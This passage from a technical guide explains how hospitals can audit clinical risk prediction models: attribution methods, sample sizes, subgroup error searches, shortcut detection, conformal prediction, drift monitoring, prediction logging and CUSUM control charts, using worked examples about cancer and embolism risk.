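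Suppose, for example, that a model has two correlated inputs, cancer and chemotherapy. 10% of patients have cancer, half of those are on chemotherapy, and nobody else is. Cancer adds 1.2 to the true log-odds, with or without chemotherapy, but the model gives the cancer entry no weight and adds 1.2 for chemotherapy instead. Its predictions are therefore right for treated cancer patients and far too low for untreated ones.

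| Patient | Log-odds missing from the prediction | Interventional: cancer | Interventional: chemotherapy | Observational: cancer | Observational: chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no chemotherapy | 1.2 | 0 | −0.06 | +0.27 | −0.33 |
| Cancer and chemotherapy | 0 | 0 | +1.14 | +0.27 | +0.87 |

The +0.27 for the untreated patient is the average of 0.54 and 0, the changes when the software reveals cancer before and after the absence of chemotherapy. Since 5% of all patients are on chemotherapy, the model adds 0.06 on average. If the software reveals cancer first, the chance of chemotherapy rises to 50% and the expected addition rises to 0.60, a change of 0.54. If it reveals the absence of chemotherapy first, revealing cancer then changes nothing.

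The observational version hides the under-weighting, because a doctor who saw +0.27 would conclude that the model had used the cancer entry when it hadn't. The interventional version correctly gives the entry a value of zero, but it also gives zero for the treated patient, whose prediction is right. An auditor who took the zero as proof of under-weighting would wrongly find a fault in that prediction. Each version gives cancer the same value for both patients, so the cancer attribution alone can't distinguish the correct prediction from the badly wrong one.

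*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) shows that, in a linear model, the interventional values equal the model's weights multiplied by the inputs. This makes them better for finding out what a model uses. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) adds that different attribution methods agree when the model is additive. This is true if they all compare the patient with the same fixed reference values, but not for the observational values, as the additive model in the table shows. The results also depend on which reference is used. If the software compares a cancer patient with a typical patient on a cancer ward, cancer gets no credit.

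Even a perfect model can have attributions that look wrong. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an invented example of a blood glucose test for diabetes, taken after patients have eaten breakfast. Breakfast raises glucose but does not affect who has diabetes, yet the observational Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective. A glucose level of 130 after 60 grams of carbohydrate means a 21% chance of diabetes, while the same level after 100 grams means a chance below 0.1%, because the food explains the reading.

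Martin and Haufe conclude that Shapley values calculated from data alone are unsuitable for checking models, and propose a version that uses causal knowledge. In their example, this version assigns breakfast no importance. That is correct as an account of what causes diabetes, but a diagnostic model should still use breakfast to interpret the glucose result. Similarly, cancer can explain a high D-dimer, so a low or negative attribution for cancer is not by itself evidence that the model under-weights it.

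Heat maps have similar problems. Some methods cover part of an image and measure how the output changes, but a chest X-ray with a grey square over the heart is unrealistic, as is a patient record with impossible blood results. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so covering a few of them may change the output little even if the region matters. A factor such as cancer may also have no location in the image. The auditor can still test it by taking cancer status from the patient's record and comparing the model's probabilities with outcomes.

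### How many patients the tests need

The number of patients depends on the size of the error that the hospital wants to detect. Let *p*₀ be the model's average prediction for patients with the factor and *p*₁ their real rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the standard approximation is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

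With a prediction of 8% and a real rate of 15%, the top of the fraction is 0.532 + 0.300 and the bottom is 0.07. Squaring the fraction gives about 140 patients with cancer, though an exact test needs somewhat more.

| Average prediction | Real rate | Patients with the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | about 140 |
| 8% | 12% | about 400 |
| 8% | 10% | about 1,540 |
| 4.5% (near the threshold) | 9% | about 210 |

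One in ten of the department's patients has cancer, so a silent trial needs about 1,400 people to include 140 cancer patients. The test near the threshold needs 210 cancer patients with predictions between 3% and 7%. Only 30% of cancer patients have predictions in that range, so the trial would need about 700 cancer patients, or 7,000 people.

Detecting an error takes fewer patients than measuring it. With 140 cancer patients and 21 embolisms, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.3 to 2.8, which excludes 1 but leaves the size of the error uncertain. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each for a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model. Among patients with predictions below 5%, the observed rates ranged from about 0% to 30% by chance alone.

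When a hospital has too few patients, it should report a confidence interval and not rely on a p-value. Suppose 6 of its 40 cancer patients had an embolism when the model predicted 3.2 (8%). An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 30%, so the model's 8% could be about right or nearly four times too low. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* used this type of interval to compare outcome rates between patient groups. With 40 patients, an exact test would miss a true rate of 15% about three times in four. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* warns against treating such imprecise results as proof of fairness.

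The hospital can extend the silent trial or pool its data with other hospitals that run the same version of the model. Pooling works only if the hospitals record cancer in the same way, and the auditor should check that the ratio is similar at each site before combining the data. The auditor can also combine related factors, such as different types of active cancer, if doctors expect them to have similar effects. Offset regression with a penalty on large corrections, which Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues used, makes extreme estimates less likely. But the penalty pulls *g* towards zero, so a small penalized *g* doesn't show that the model gives cancer enough weight. Meanwhile, the auditor can still use edited records to test whether the model responds to cancer at all.

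### A risk that treatment has hidden

Neither the observed-to-expected ratio nor offset regression can detect when a model has learned that a risk factor is harmless because hospitals treated patients with it well. In the invented version of the pneumonia example, the predicted death rate of 8% for patients with asthma is correct at a hospital that sends them all to intensive care, so the ratio is 1.00 and *g* is zero. More data from that hospital would make these estimates more precise but would not reveal the problem.

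Adding asthma to a record lowers the log-odds by 0.25, which is a warning sign because doctors expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. The curve for asthma in an additive model would show the same effect. Neither result proves an error, since the prediction is correct for patients who get intensive care, but both are reasons for the auditor to examine treatment.

Next, the auditor compares how often and how soon patients with and without asthma went to intensive care. If nearly all the patients with asthma went, the auditor can look for a hospital or a period with a different policy. Vallée cautions that differences in care between hospitals can be real causes of patients' outcomes, so a model should not always ignore them. The auditor can use these differences as evidence. At a hospital that sends only half of its asthma patients to intensive care, 14% die, and the observed-to-expected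 ratio is 1.75. The model fails there, although it passed at the first hospital, because the treatment differs.

Patients with the risk factor who did not receive intensive care also provide evidence. Doctors probably withheld it from those who looked least ill, so these patients' death rate should understate the danger of going without it. A rate still well above the model's prediction is strong evidence against the model, but a low rate does not settle the question.

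A randomized trial of the treatment provides the best evidence, if one exists. If a trial in similar patients found that intensive care cuts deaths by 60%, the auditor can divide the observed 8% by 0.4 to get the untreated risk of 20%. A hospital needs this figure if it plans to use the model to decide who gets intensive care.

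## Finding errors without knowing where to look

An auditor who tests only the risk factors they thought of, such as cancer, age and recent surgery, may never learn that the model also underestimates the risk of nursing-home residents. Software can look for such overlooked groups by searching the model's errors for patterns, but these searches can produce many false alarms. Other methods flag individual estimates that are probably wrong, so that a doctor can disregard them, but they often miss errors that occur because the model gives a risk factor too little weight.

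### Groups hidden within a diagnosis

A single diagnosis can include groups of patients on whom a model performs very differently. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. They examined a model that was trained on 112,120 public chest X-rays and detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

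Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

The team found a smaller gap in a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, and it missed about four of them.

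Specialists can look for hidden groups by labelling every subtype of a disease in advance, but this is slow and covers only the subtypes they think of. They can also read through the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Software can help by clustering images according to the model's internal features, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from each image. When Oakden-Rayner's team clustered the pneumothorax images, 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. Clustering failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model was poor at detecting degenerative joint disease, but the disease was almost as common in the low-error cluster (8%) as in the high-error one (12%).

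*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't help with its task. If the errors come from how a technician took the image, the network's internal features may contain little trace of the cause. The patient's record may not help either, because it often lacks the information needed to define the group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method, CAPRA, for exposing groups in that situation.

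### A tree fitted to the model's errors

When the data are in a table, a decision tree can divide patients into groups in which the model performs differently. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, describe several ways to build one. An auditor looking for underestimated risk could adapt their approach as follows:

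1. Divide the patients at random into a search half and a confirmation half.
2. For each patient in the search half, subtract the predicted probability from the outcome, which is 1 for an embolism and 0 otherwise. A patient with an embolism and a prediction of 4% has an error of +0.96, and one without an embolism has an error of −0.04. These errors average about zero in a group whose probabilities are correct.
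3. Have the software try splitting the patients at every value of every recorded characteristic, including those the model doesn't use. Each split gets a score: (difference in average error between the two sides / standard error of that difference)².
4. Keep the split with the highest score and repeat the search on each side. Stop after two or three levels, or when a group would have fewer than about 200 patients.
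5. Remove splits that don't hold up in cross-validation, which repeatedly builds the tree on part of the search half and checks it on the rest.
6. Calculate the observed-to-expected ratio of each remaining group in the confirmation half.

Zhang and colleagues mostly use squared error or AUROC, and neither suits this purpose. If every cancer patient in the invented department got a correct prediction of 15% and every other patient got a correct prediction of 5%, the average squared error would be 0.13 for cancer patients and 0.05 for the others. The tree would single out cancer patients although nothing was wrong. A search based on AUROC could miss the real fault, because AUROC measures only how well the predictions rank patients.

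Suppose that the search in the department produces three groups:

| Group | Score | Patients in each half | Embolisms expected in each half | Found in search half (ratio) | Found in confirmation half (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active cancer | 25 | 500 | 40 | 78 (1.95) | 72 (1.80) |
| No cancer, lives in a nursing home | 13 | 200 | 13 | 29 (2.23) | 23 (1.77) |
| No cancer, lives elsewhere, arrived between midnight and 3 a.m. | 8 | 300 | 15 | 25 (1.67) | 15 (1.00) |

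All three ratios are lower in the confirmation half because the search picks the groups that look worst, and some of them look bad partly by luck. The fault among night arrivals disappears, but the one among nursing-home residents, which nobody had listed, remains.

Small datasets can make the groups unreliable. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 patients each. When the model was equally accurate for everyone, the three versions of their method found false groups in 2% to 9% of runs. When a single yes-or-no characteristic separated patients with larger errors from the rest, they recovered the correct groups in 86% to 96% of runs. When the model mishandled two characteristics, which divided patients into four groups, they recovered the correct groups in only 3% to 7% of runs.

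They also applied a tree to a lung cancer risk model, using data from 48,909 participants in a screening trial. In 70% of 1,000 repetitions, it found no groups with different AUROCs. The model therefore seems to rank risk about equally well across groups, but AUROC doesn't measure whether any group's predicted probabilities were too low.

### False discoveries

If an auditor tests 200 groups at the 5% level and the model is right about all of them, about ten will fail by chance. The tree has the same problem. A meaningless split scores 1 on average, but the best of 200 independent ones typically scores about 8.5, so the night arrivals' score of 8 was unremarkable.

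The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 200 groups is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.00025. This makes real errors harder to find. With 140 cancer patients, the chance of detecting the department's error falls from 80% to about 33%.

Setting aside half of the data for confirmation reduces this problem because only the groups that the search found need testing. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With three groups, the limits are 1.7%, 2.5% and 5%. The p-value for cancer is far below 1.7%, and the one for nursing-home residents is about 1%, below the 2.5% limit, so both faults are confirmed.

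A search that doesn't correct for the number of groups tested can still be useful if it is presented as exploratory. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) tested a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care, and flagged five groups without this correction. The AUROC was 0.85 among patients aged 80 or over, compared with 0.90 overall. That gap is probably real because the group had 1,840 patients, but the confidence intervals for smaller groups included the overall figure.

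A clinician should then read a sample of the cases in each confirmed group, because the reference standard may be wrong. Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, trained a model to recognize heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG). They checked whether any diagnosis code was unusually common or rare among the model's confident errors, and limited the false discovery rate (the expected share of flagged codes that are false alarms) to 1%.

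A cardiologist also reviewed 20 ECGs from a Brazilian dataset for which the model's prediction had confidently contradicted the label. Eight of the ten supposed false alarms showed a classic heart attack pattern, and the cardiologist often agreed with the model over the original label. The cardiologist knew the model's prediction, which may have influenced this judgement. Half of the ten missed cases also showed clear heart attack patterns, so the review confirmed that some of the model's errors were real.

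### A search of hospital records

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) developed a search method called AFISP in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. They used 60,998 patient records from five hospitals to test it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The model's overall AUROC was 0.986.

The researchers chose 91 characteristics that could define a group, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex and the circumstances of admission. AFISP used these to estimate the model's expected error for each kind of patient, then selected the patients with the largest expected errors. In the worst 10%, the model's AUROC fell below 0.944, the AUROC of a comparison model, which the researchers had set as the minimum.

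A second program looked for descriptions of up to three characteristics that distinguished this 10% from everyone else. Its descriptions could identify 80% of the patients in the worst tenth while wrongly including about 14% of the others. The researchers tested whether the AUROC in each described group was below 0.944, applied Holm's correction and discarded groups with small differences.

Thirteen groups remained. Performance was worst among the 562 patients with both anemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the groups combined two or more characteristics, so testing one characteristic at a time would not have identified them. Many groups overlapped, and eight involved lung disease or respiratory failure.

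An exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations flagged 748 groups, including all 13 that AFISP had found. A clinician could review 13 groups but would struggle to review 748. However, AFISP may miss more faults. In simulations with one planted fault, the exhaustive search found it in 95% of runs and AFISP in 83%, though this difference could be due to chance.

A low AUROC does not show that a group's predicted probabilities are too low. Patients with sepsis, another of the 13 groups, are all seriously ill, which makes them harder to rank. The auditor therefore still has to compare observed and expected cases in each group. Subbaswamy and colleagues also had no data from outside the hospital network to confirm the groups. No search can find a fault in patients missing from the data.

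An auditor with less data can test whether the model gives wrong probabilities for any group before trying to identify the group. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, use part of the audit data to train several models that predict the errors of the model under test. They then sort the remaining patients by predicted error and add up the actual errors, weighted by the predicted ones, starting with the patients whose risk the model seems to underestimate most. If the running total climbs higher than it would by chance, the model underestimates risk for at least one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a related test for groups in which a model has become less accurate over time.

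Feng's team tried the method on a random forest that predicted whether patients at a San Francisco hospital would die within a year. With audit samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients, the method detected that the model underestimated risk by more than 2.5 percentage points in up to 100% of repetitions, over five times the rate of older tests. Further plots showed that the problem was among patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%. A second random forest was poor at finding the first one's errors, probably because both had learned the same patterns. An auditor should therefore include a different type of model in the search.

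### Shortcuts in images

The chest drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the disease in the training data without being a sign of it. The hospital where a patient had an X-ray can be another. If 30% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and 5% of another's do, a model can improve its score by recognizing the hospital.

Vallée recommends testing for this by freezing the part of the model that produces the internal features and training a simple classifier to predict the hospital, scanner or department from them. With equal numbers of images from two hospitals, guessing would be right half the time, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time on new images shows that the features reveal the hospital. The auditor can then calculate the diagnostic model's AUROC for each hospital. A model with an AUROC of 0.90 on the combined images but 0.78 within each hospital gets part of its score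 from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor at either one.

The presence of such information doesn't prove that it causes errors. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) examined chest X-ray models whose error rates varied with the patient's age. The models' internal features could be used to predict age to within about 12 years on average, slightly better than always guessing the average age. To test whether this information caused the unequal errors, the researchers trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs, varying how strongly each encoded age.

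Model versions with more age information had slightly more unequal error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers altered the training data so that patients with fluid were 11 years older on average than those without it, and disappeared when they balanced the ages. Among versions with similar amounts of age information, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the altered data.

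A skin model contained a lot of information about age and detected acne less well in older patients. Changing the amount of age information had no clear effect on this inequality, so it probably had another cause. These experiments require retraining the model many times, so the developer will usually have to do them.

Automatic shortcut detectors also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo et al., 2026) tested detectors on artificial data with no shortcut, and three of them reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms, but this rule would miss weak shortcuts, which only five detected. On one set of real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex as a shortcut. Without the three unreliable detectors, three to five of the remaining ten did.

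### Unfamiliar patients and disagreeing models

Software can also withhold an estimate and leave the decision to the doctor, but it is hard to know when it should. An estimate can be uncertain because the findings fit several diagnoses, in which case another test may help. It can also be uncertain because the patient is unlike anyone in the training data, in which case the doctor should not rely on the model. When a model gives a risk factor too little weight, often neither problem is present, so checking for them may not reveal the error.

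To detect unfamiliar patients, software measures how far their inputs or internal features are from those in the training data. It might flag anyone farther away than 99% of the training patients. This would probably catch a child's X-ray sent to a model trained on adults. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that such methods detect obvious outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how technicians take images. These methods would also miss most of the department's cancer patients, who make up a tenth of all patients and so are well represented in the training data.

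Another method is to train several models and flag patients on whom they disagree. For a patient with an unusual mix of symptoms, five models might give probabilities of 3%, 6%, 9%, 14% and 20%, and a doctor would be right to distrust them all. But if the training records omit many cancers, all five models will learn too small a weight for cancer. They might then give a cancer patient 3.7%, 3.9%, 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3% when the correct figure is 8%. Adding more models trained on the same records would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

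A silent trial can measure this weakness. Suppose the models disagree about 1,000 of the department's 10,000 patients, including six of the 60 cancer patients whose embolisms scored below 5%. Flagging disagreements would catch 10% of those errors by flagging 10% of all patients, which is no better than choosing patients at random.

Disagreement between models can also help find groups that need closer testing. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared a random forest with logistic regression across 158 groups of intensive care patients. The difference in AUROC was clearly above a preset minimum in nine groups, but only the group with heart diagnoses was large enough for a firm conclusion. The estimated difference was largest in heart patients aged 80 or over, but that group was too small to confirm it. The comparison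 does not show which model is wrong, and logistic regression was less accurate overall, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly is a similar check with the same weakness. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues used six small open models to compare it with other ways to detect wrong diagnoses in published case reports. Their own method has the model write imaginary cases of each possible diagnosis, then measures which most resemble the real patient's case.

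The AUROC in the table below is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Source of the uncertainty score | AUROC for detecting errors | Errors caught if 10% of correct answers are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.584 | about 16% |
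| Probability of the answer's token | 0.760 | about 39% |
| Comparison with imaginary cases | 0.923 | about 77% |

The new method also changed the diagnoses, which were 96% accurate on average, compared with 46% to 52% for the usual ways of questioning the models. Each score was therefore tested on a different set of errors. Sharma and colleagues report that the advantage remained after they accounted for accuracy.

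Even a good method for flagging errors raises many false alarms when errors are rare. If 40 of 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, a method that flags 77% of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the correct ones would catch 31 errors and raise 96 false alarms. About three in four flags would be false alarms, and busy doctors might start ignoring the flags.

### Sets of diagnoses with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible ones and guarantees how often, on average, the set will include the correct one. It works with any model that gives each diagnosis a probability, even if those probabilities are badly calibrated.

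For example, a hospital that wants 90% coverage could take 99 past patients with known diagnoses and list the probability the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. It would then sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as its cutoff, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If the cutoff is 12%, the set for each new patient will contain every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

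| Patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism | Asthma | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 55% | 25% | 13% | 7% | Pneumonia, heart failure, embolism |
| Active cancer | 60% | 24% | 8% | 8% | Pneumonia, heart failure |

If new patients resemble the 99 past ones, on average at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct diagnosis. But the second patient's set leaves out embolism because the model gives cancer too little weight. If the model had given embolism the correct probability of 15%, the set would have included it.

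The 90% guarantee can hold across all patients but fail for those with cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, the sets might contain the correct diagnosis for 828 of the 900 without cancer (92%) and 72 of the 100 with it (72%), or 900 patients in total (90%). Feng and colleagues explain that ordinary conformal methods guarantee only this overall rate. Newer versions can extend the guarantee to groups named in advance, but Feng and colleagues cite a proof that no useful method can extend it to every kind of patient.

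The hospital can partly solve the problem by calculating a separate cutoff from past cancer patients. This raises cancer patients' average coverage to 90%, usually by making their sets larger. But the sets could still miss most of their embolisms. Of the department's 1,000 cancer patients, 150 have an embolism. If the sets were right for the other 850 but missed 100 of the 150 embolisms, coverage would still be 90%. The auditor therefore needs to measure coverage among cancer patients who turned out to have an embolism.

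## Monitoring a model in use

A model that did well in a silent trial can fail later, when a laboratory changes a test, a software update drops a code or different patients start to arrive. It may also have faults that the trial missed. A hospital can monitor for both problems, but the earliest signals give the least information about whether the model's probabilities are right.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
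|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A missing code, a changed laboratory test, a new mix of patients | Whether any prediction is wrong |
| Predictions and alert rates | At once | A change large enough to affect the model's output | Whether the patients changed or the model failed |
| Clinicians' overrides | Days | Groups for whom clinicians often disagree with the model | Errors that clinicians accept |
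| Confirmed diagnoses | Weeks to months | Probabilities that are too high or too low | Disease that nobody found |

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the patients or the link between inputs and disease. If a model has given a risk factor too little weight since the first day, that fault isn't drift. Every month, 10% of patients in the invented department have cancer, and the model's average predicted probability across all patients is 8%. Nothing changes, so comparing this month's inputs and predictions with last month's can't reveal the fault.

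### Drift in inputs and predictions

Some faults show up within days. Suppose the department sees 1,000 patients a month, or about 33 a day, about three of whom have a cancer code. If a software update stopped passing on the code, no cancer codes would appear. Two days in a row without one would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

Gradual changes are harder to notice. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk first. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one of the model's 48 inputs in mid-2023. The input was the patient's latest level of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release. Clalit traced the shift to a new testing kit it had introduced in March.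 The values moved away from the training data gradually over 18 months, probably because a patient's latest result changes only when the patient has another test.

To estimate the effect, the researchers reran the model at three-month intervals with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. Monitoring had detected a real change within months, but it had little effect on predicted risk. The same shift in an input with a larger weight could have changed which patients the nurses called. After an input alarm, a hospital should therefore rerun the model with corrected values to see how many patients are affected.

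Software can automate such comparisons with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of patients scored below 5% during the silent trial and 78% do so this month, the gap at a score of 5% is 8 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each period, a largest gap of about 6 points is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 in each, about 2 points is enough, so a large hospital will get alarms about trivial changes.

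Pooling data from several hospitals can hide a change at one of them. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues simulated this in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), using a model that predicts whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. They altered some of the predictions at four sites and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check batches of predictions for changes. A single monitor for all the sites detected 55% of the altered batches. Separate monitors that compared each site with its own earlier predictions detected 86%, but they also raised false alarms for 14% of unaltered batches, compared with 7% for the single monitor. Comparing each site with the pooled predictions instead raised the false alarm rate to 35%. The experiment was small, and two of the sites had only 11 and 14 earlier predictions. It shows only that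 the test can detect altered predictions, which may not be wrong enough to harm patients.

The timing of alarms can also reveal problems. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON recalculates intensive care patients' risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. Clinicians reported frequent alarms just after admission. Noori and colleagues checked the stored predictions for 212 admissions and found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors are already paying close attention. The hospital stopped sending those alarms.

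The same records showed a more dangerous fault that clinicians could not have seen at the bedside. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to predict lower risk when the last test was old, much as the pneumonia model did when a test was missing. Its developers had looked for this effect before launch but found only a minor one, because their analysis excluded times when key measurements were missing.

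### Overrides and confirmed diagnoses

Sorting overrides by risk factor can give the hospital an early hint that the model under-weights one of them. Suppose the department's doctors scan 30% of cancer patients who score below 5%, but only 8% of other patients with scores that low. The doctors evidently think the model underestimates the risk for cancer patients. The share of these cancer patients' scans that find an embolism gives a first indication of whether the doctors are right.

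A low override rate is not reassuring, because doctors may be following the model even when it is wrong. In the invented reader test, doctors gave up 40% of their correct decisions after seeing a wrong estimate, and a hospital would record each of those cases as agreement with the model.

A dismissed alert may also have been correct. Noori and colleagues logged the use of a model that predicts worsening tetanus, following 15 patients in Ho Chi Minh City. For one patient, a clinician dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Clinicians ignored alerts more often for the sickest patients, perhaps because the danger was already obvious.

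A hospital can test a model's probabilities directly against confirmed diagnoses, but *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that these are often delayed or infeasible to obtain. The hospital also has to make this comparison separately for each group. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use a model from Epic to predict missed appointments, which are easy to confirm. Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model predicted 31.7%, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.85. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the 2.9 million predictions, so this error had almost no effect on the overall figures.

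### What to record for each prediction

All of these checks need a record of what the model received and produced at the time, because patients' records change afterwards. Noori and colleagues propose a standard format called MedLog, in which software creates a record every time a model runs. The record has nine fields. For a cancer patient in the department, they might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
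|---|---|
| Header | Record number, time of the prediction, time the software retrieved the inputs |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| User | The software that requested the prediction and the doctor who was using it |
| Target | The patient's identifier |
| Inputs | Age 71, cancer code present, D-dimer result, heart rate and so on |
| Internal artifacts | The contribution of each input to the log-odds |
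| Outputs | A probability of 4.0% and the three factors shown to the doctor |
| Outcomes | No scan; embolism diagnosed 19 days later |
| Feedback | The doctor marked the estimate as too low |

The software adds outcomes and feedback later under the same record number, so a record exists even if the model crashes or nobody learns what happened to the patient. The department should also store the action threshold in force that day and the time of each measurement. Without the measurement times, the fault in Bern would have stayed hidden. With the patient's identifier, an auditor can look up risk factors that the model doesn't use, such as living in a nursing home.

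Logs at one hospital can take up gigabytes or even terabytes a day, so hospitals may want to keep only some records. Noori and colleagues suggest random samples or fuller records for high-risk cases, but warn that the second option can bias a log towards cases that staff already recognize as unusual. When a model gives a risk factor too little weight, the low scores matter most. The tetanus system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so staff can't tell from its log alone which patients the model missed. To save space, a hospital could keep a short record of every prediction and a detailed record of a random sample.

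MedLog is still a proposal. Its developers have tested it at four sites, but hospitals and software companies have not agreed on standards for it.

### A control chart for patients with cancer

Suppose the department starts using the faulty model. Each month it sees 100 patients with cancer. The model predicts 8 embolisms among them, and doctors find 15. One such month is weak evidence of a fault. If the true average were 8, chance would produce 15 or more in about one month out of 58, so a hospital that follows dozens of groups would see such months regularly.

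A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from month to month:

new sum = old sum + embolisms found − reference value, or 0 if the result is negative

The reference value lies between the expected count and the count that the hospital wants to detect:

reference value = (15 − 8) / ln(15/8) = 7 / 0.629 = 11.1

This is the count that fits an average of 8 and an average of 15 equally well. The sum rises when a month's count fits 15 better and falls when it fits 8 better. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a run of good months from hiding a fault that starts later.

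| Month | Embolisms found | Found minus 11.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 15 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.9 | 11.7 |

With a limit of 10, the chart signals in the third month. Real counts would vary around 15, and the average time to a signal would be about 3.4 months.

The limit depends on how many false alarms the hospital will tolerate. Software can simulate many years of monthly counts that average 8, and record how long the sum takes to cross each possible limit by chance. The figures below assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events:

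| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect 15 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 150 months | 2.2 months |
| 7 | about 510 months | 2.7 months |
| 10 | about 3,200 months | 3.4 months |

A hospital that followed 40 groups of this size would get a false alarm about every four months with a limit of 5 and every six or seven years with a limit of 10, so the higher limit can be useful even though it looks far too cautious for a single chart. Real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows because patients are sicker in some months, so false alarms would be more frequent than the table suggests. Using each month's sum of predictions as the expected count, instead of a fixed 8, removes part of that variation.

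*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) instead sets the limit by fixing the chance of any false alarm over a given period. For one of the department's charts over five years, that chance is about 33% with a limit of 5 and 2% with a limit of 10.

The chart can't use a month's count until the diagnoses are complete. If the department allows three months for patients to return or for staff to find them in other hospitals' records, the third month's count is final only at the end of month six. By then, 90 cancer patients have had an embolism and the model has scored 36 of them below 5%. Missed diagnoses delay the signal further. If the department finds only 11.4 of the 15 embolisms each month, as in the earlier example of untested patients, the chart takes more than a year on average to signal.

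The expected count has to come from the model's own predictions. If the department used its first few months as the baseline, 15 embolisms a month would become the norm and the chart would never show the fault. In Bern, Noori and colleagues took this kind of baseline from the first two 18-day periods to track the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women. Their chart briefly crossed its warning limit in early 2026, probably because some periods included few patients. It could show whether the difference grew, but not whether the original difference was acceptable. Two periods are also too few to estimate normal variation well, so the limit was uncertain.

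### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

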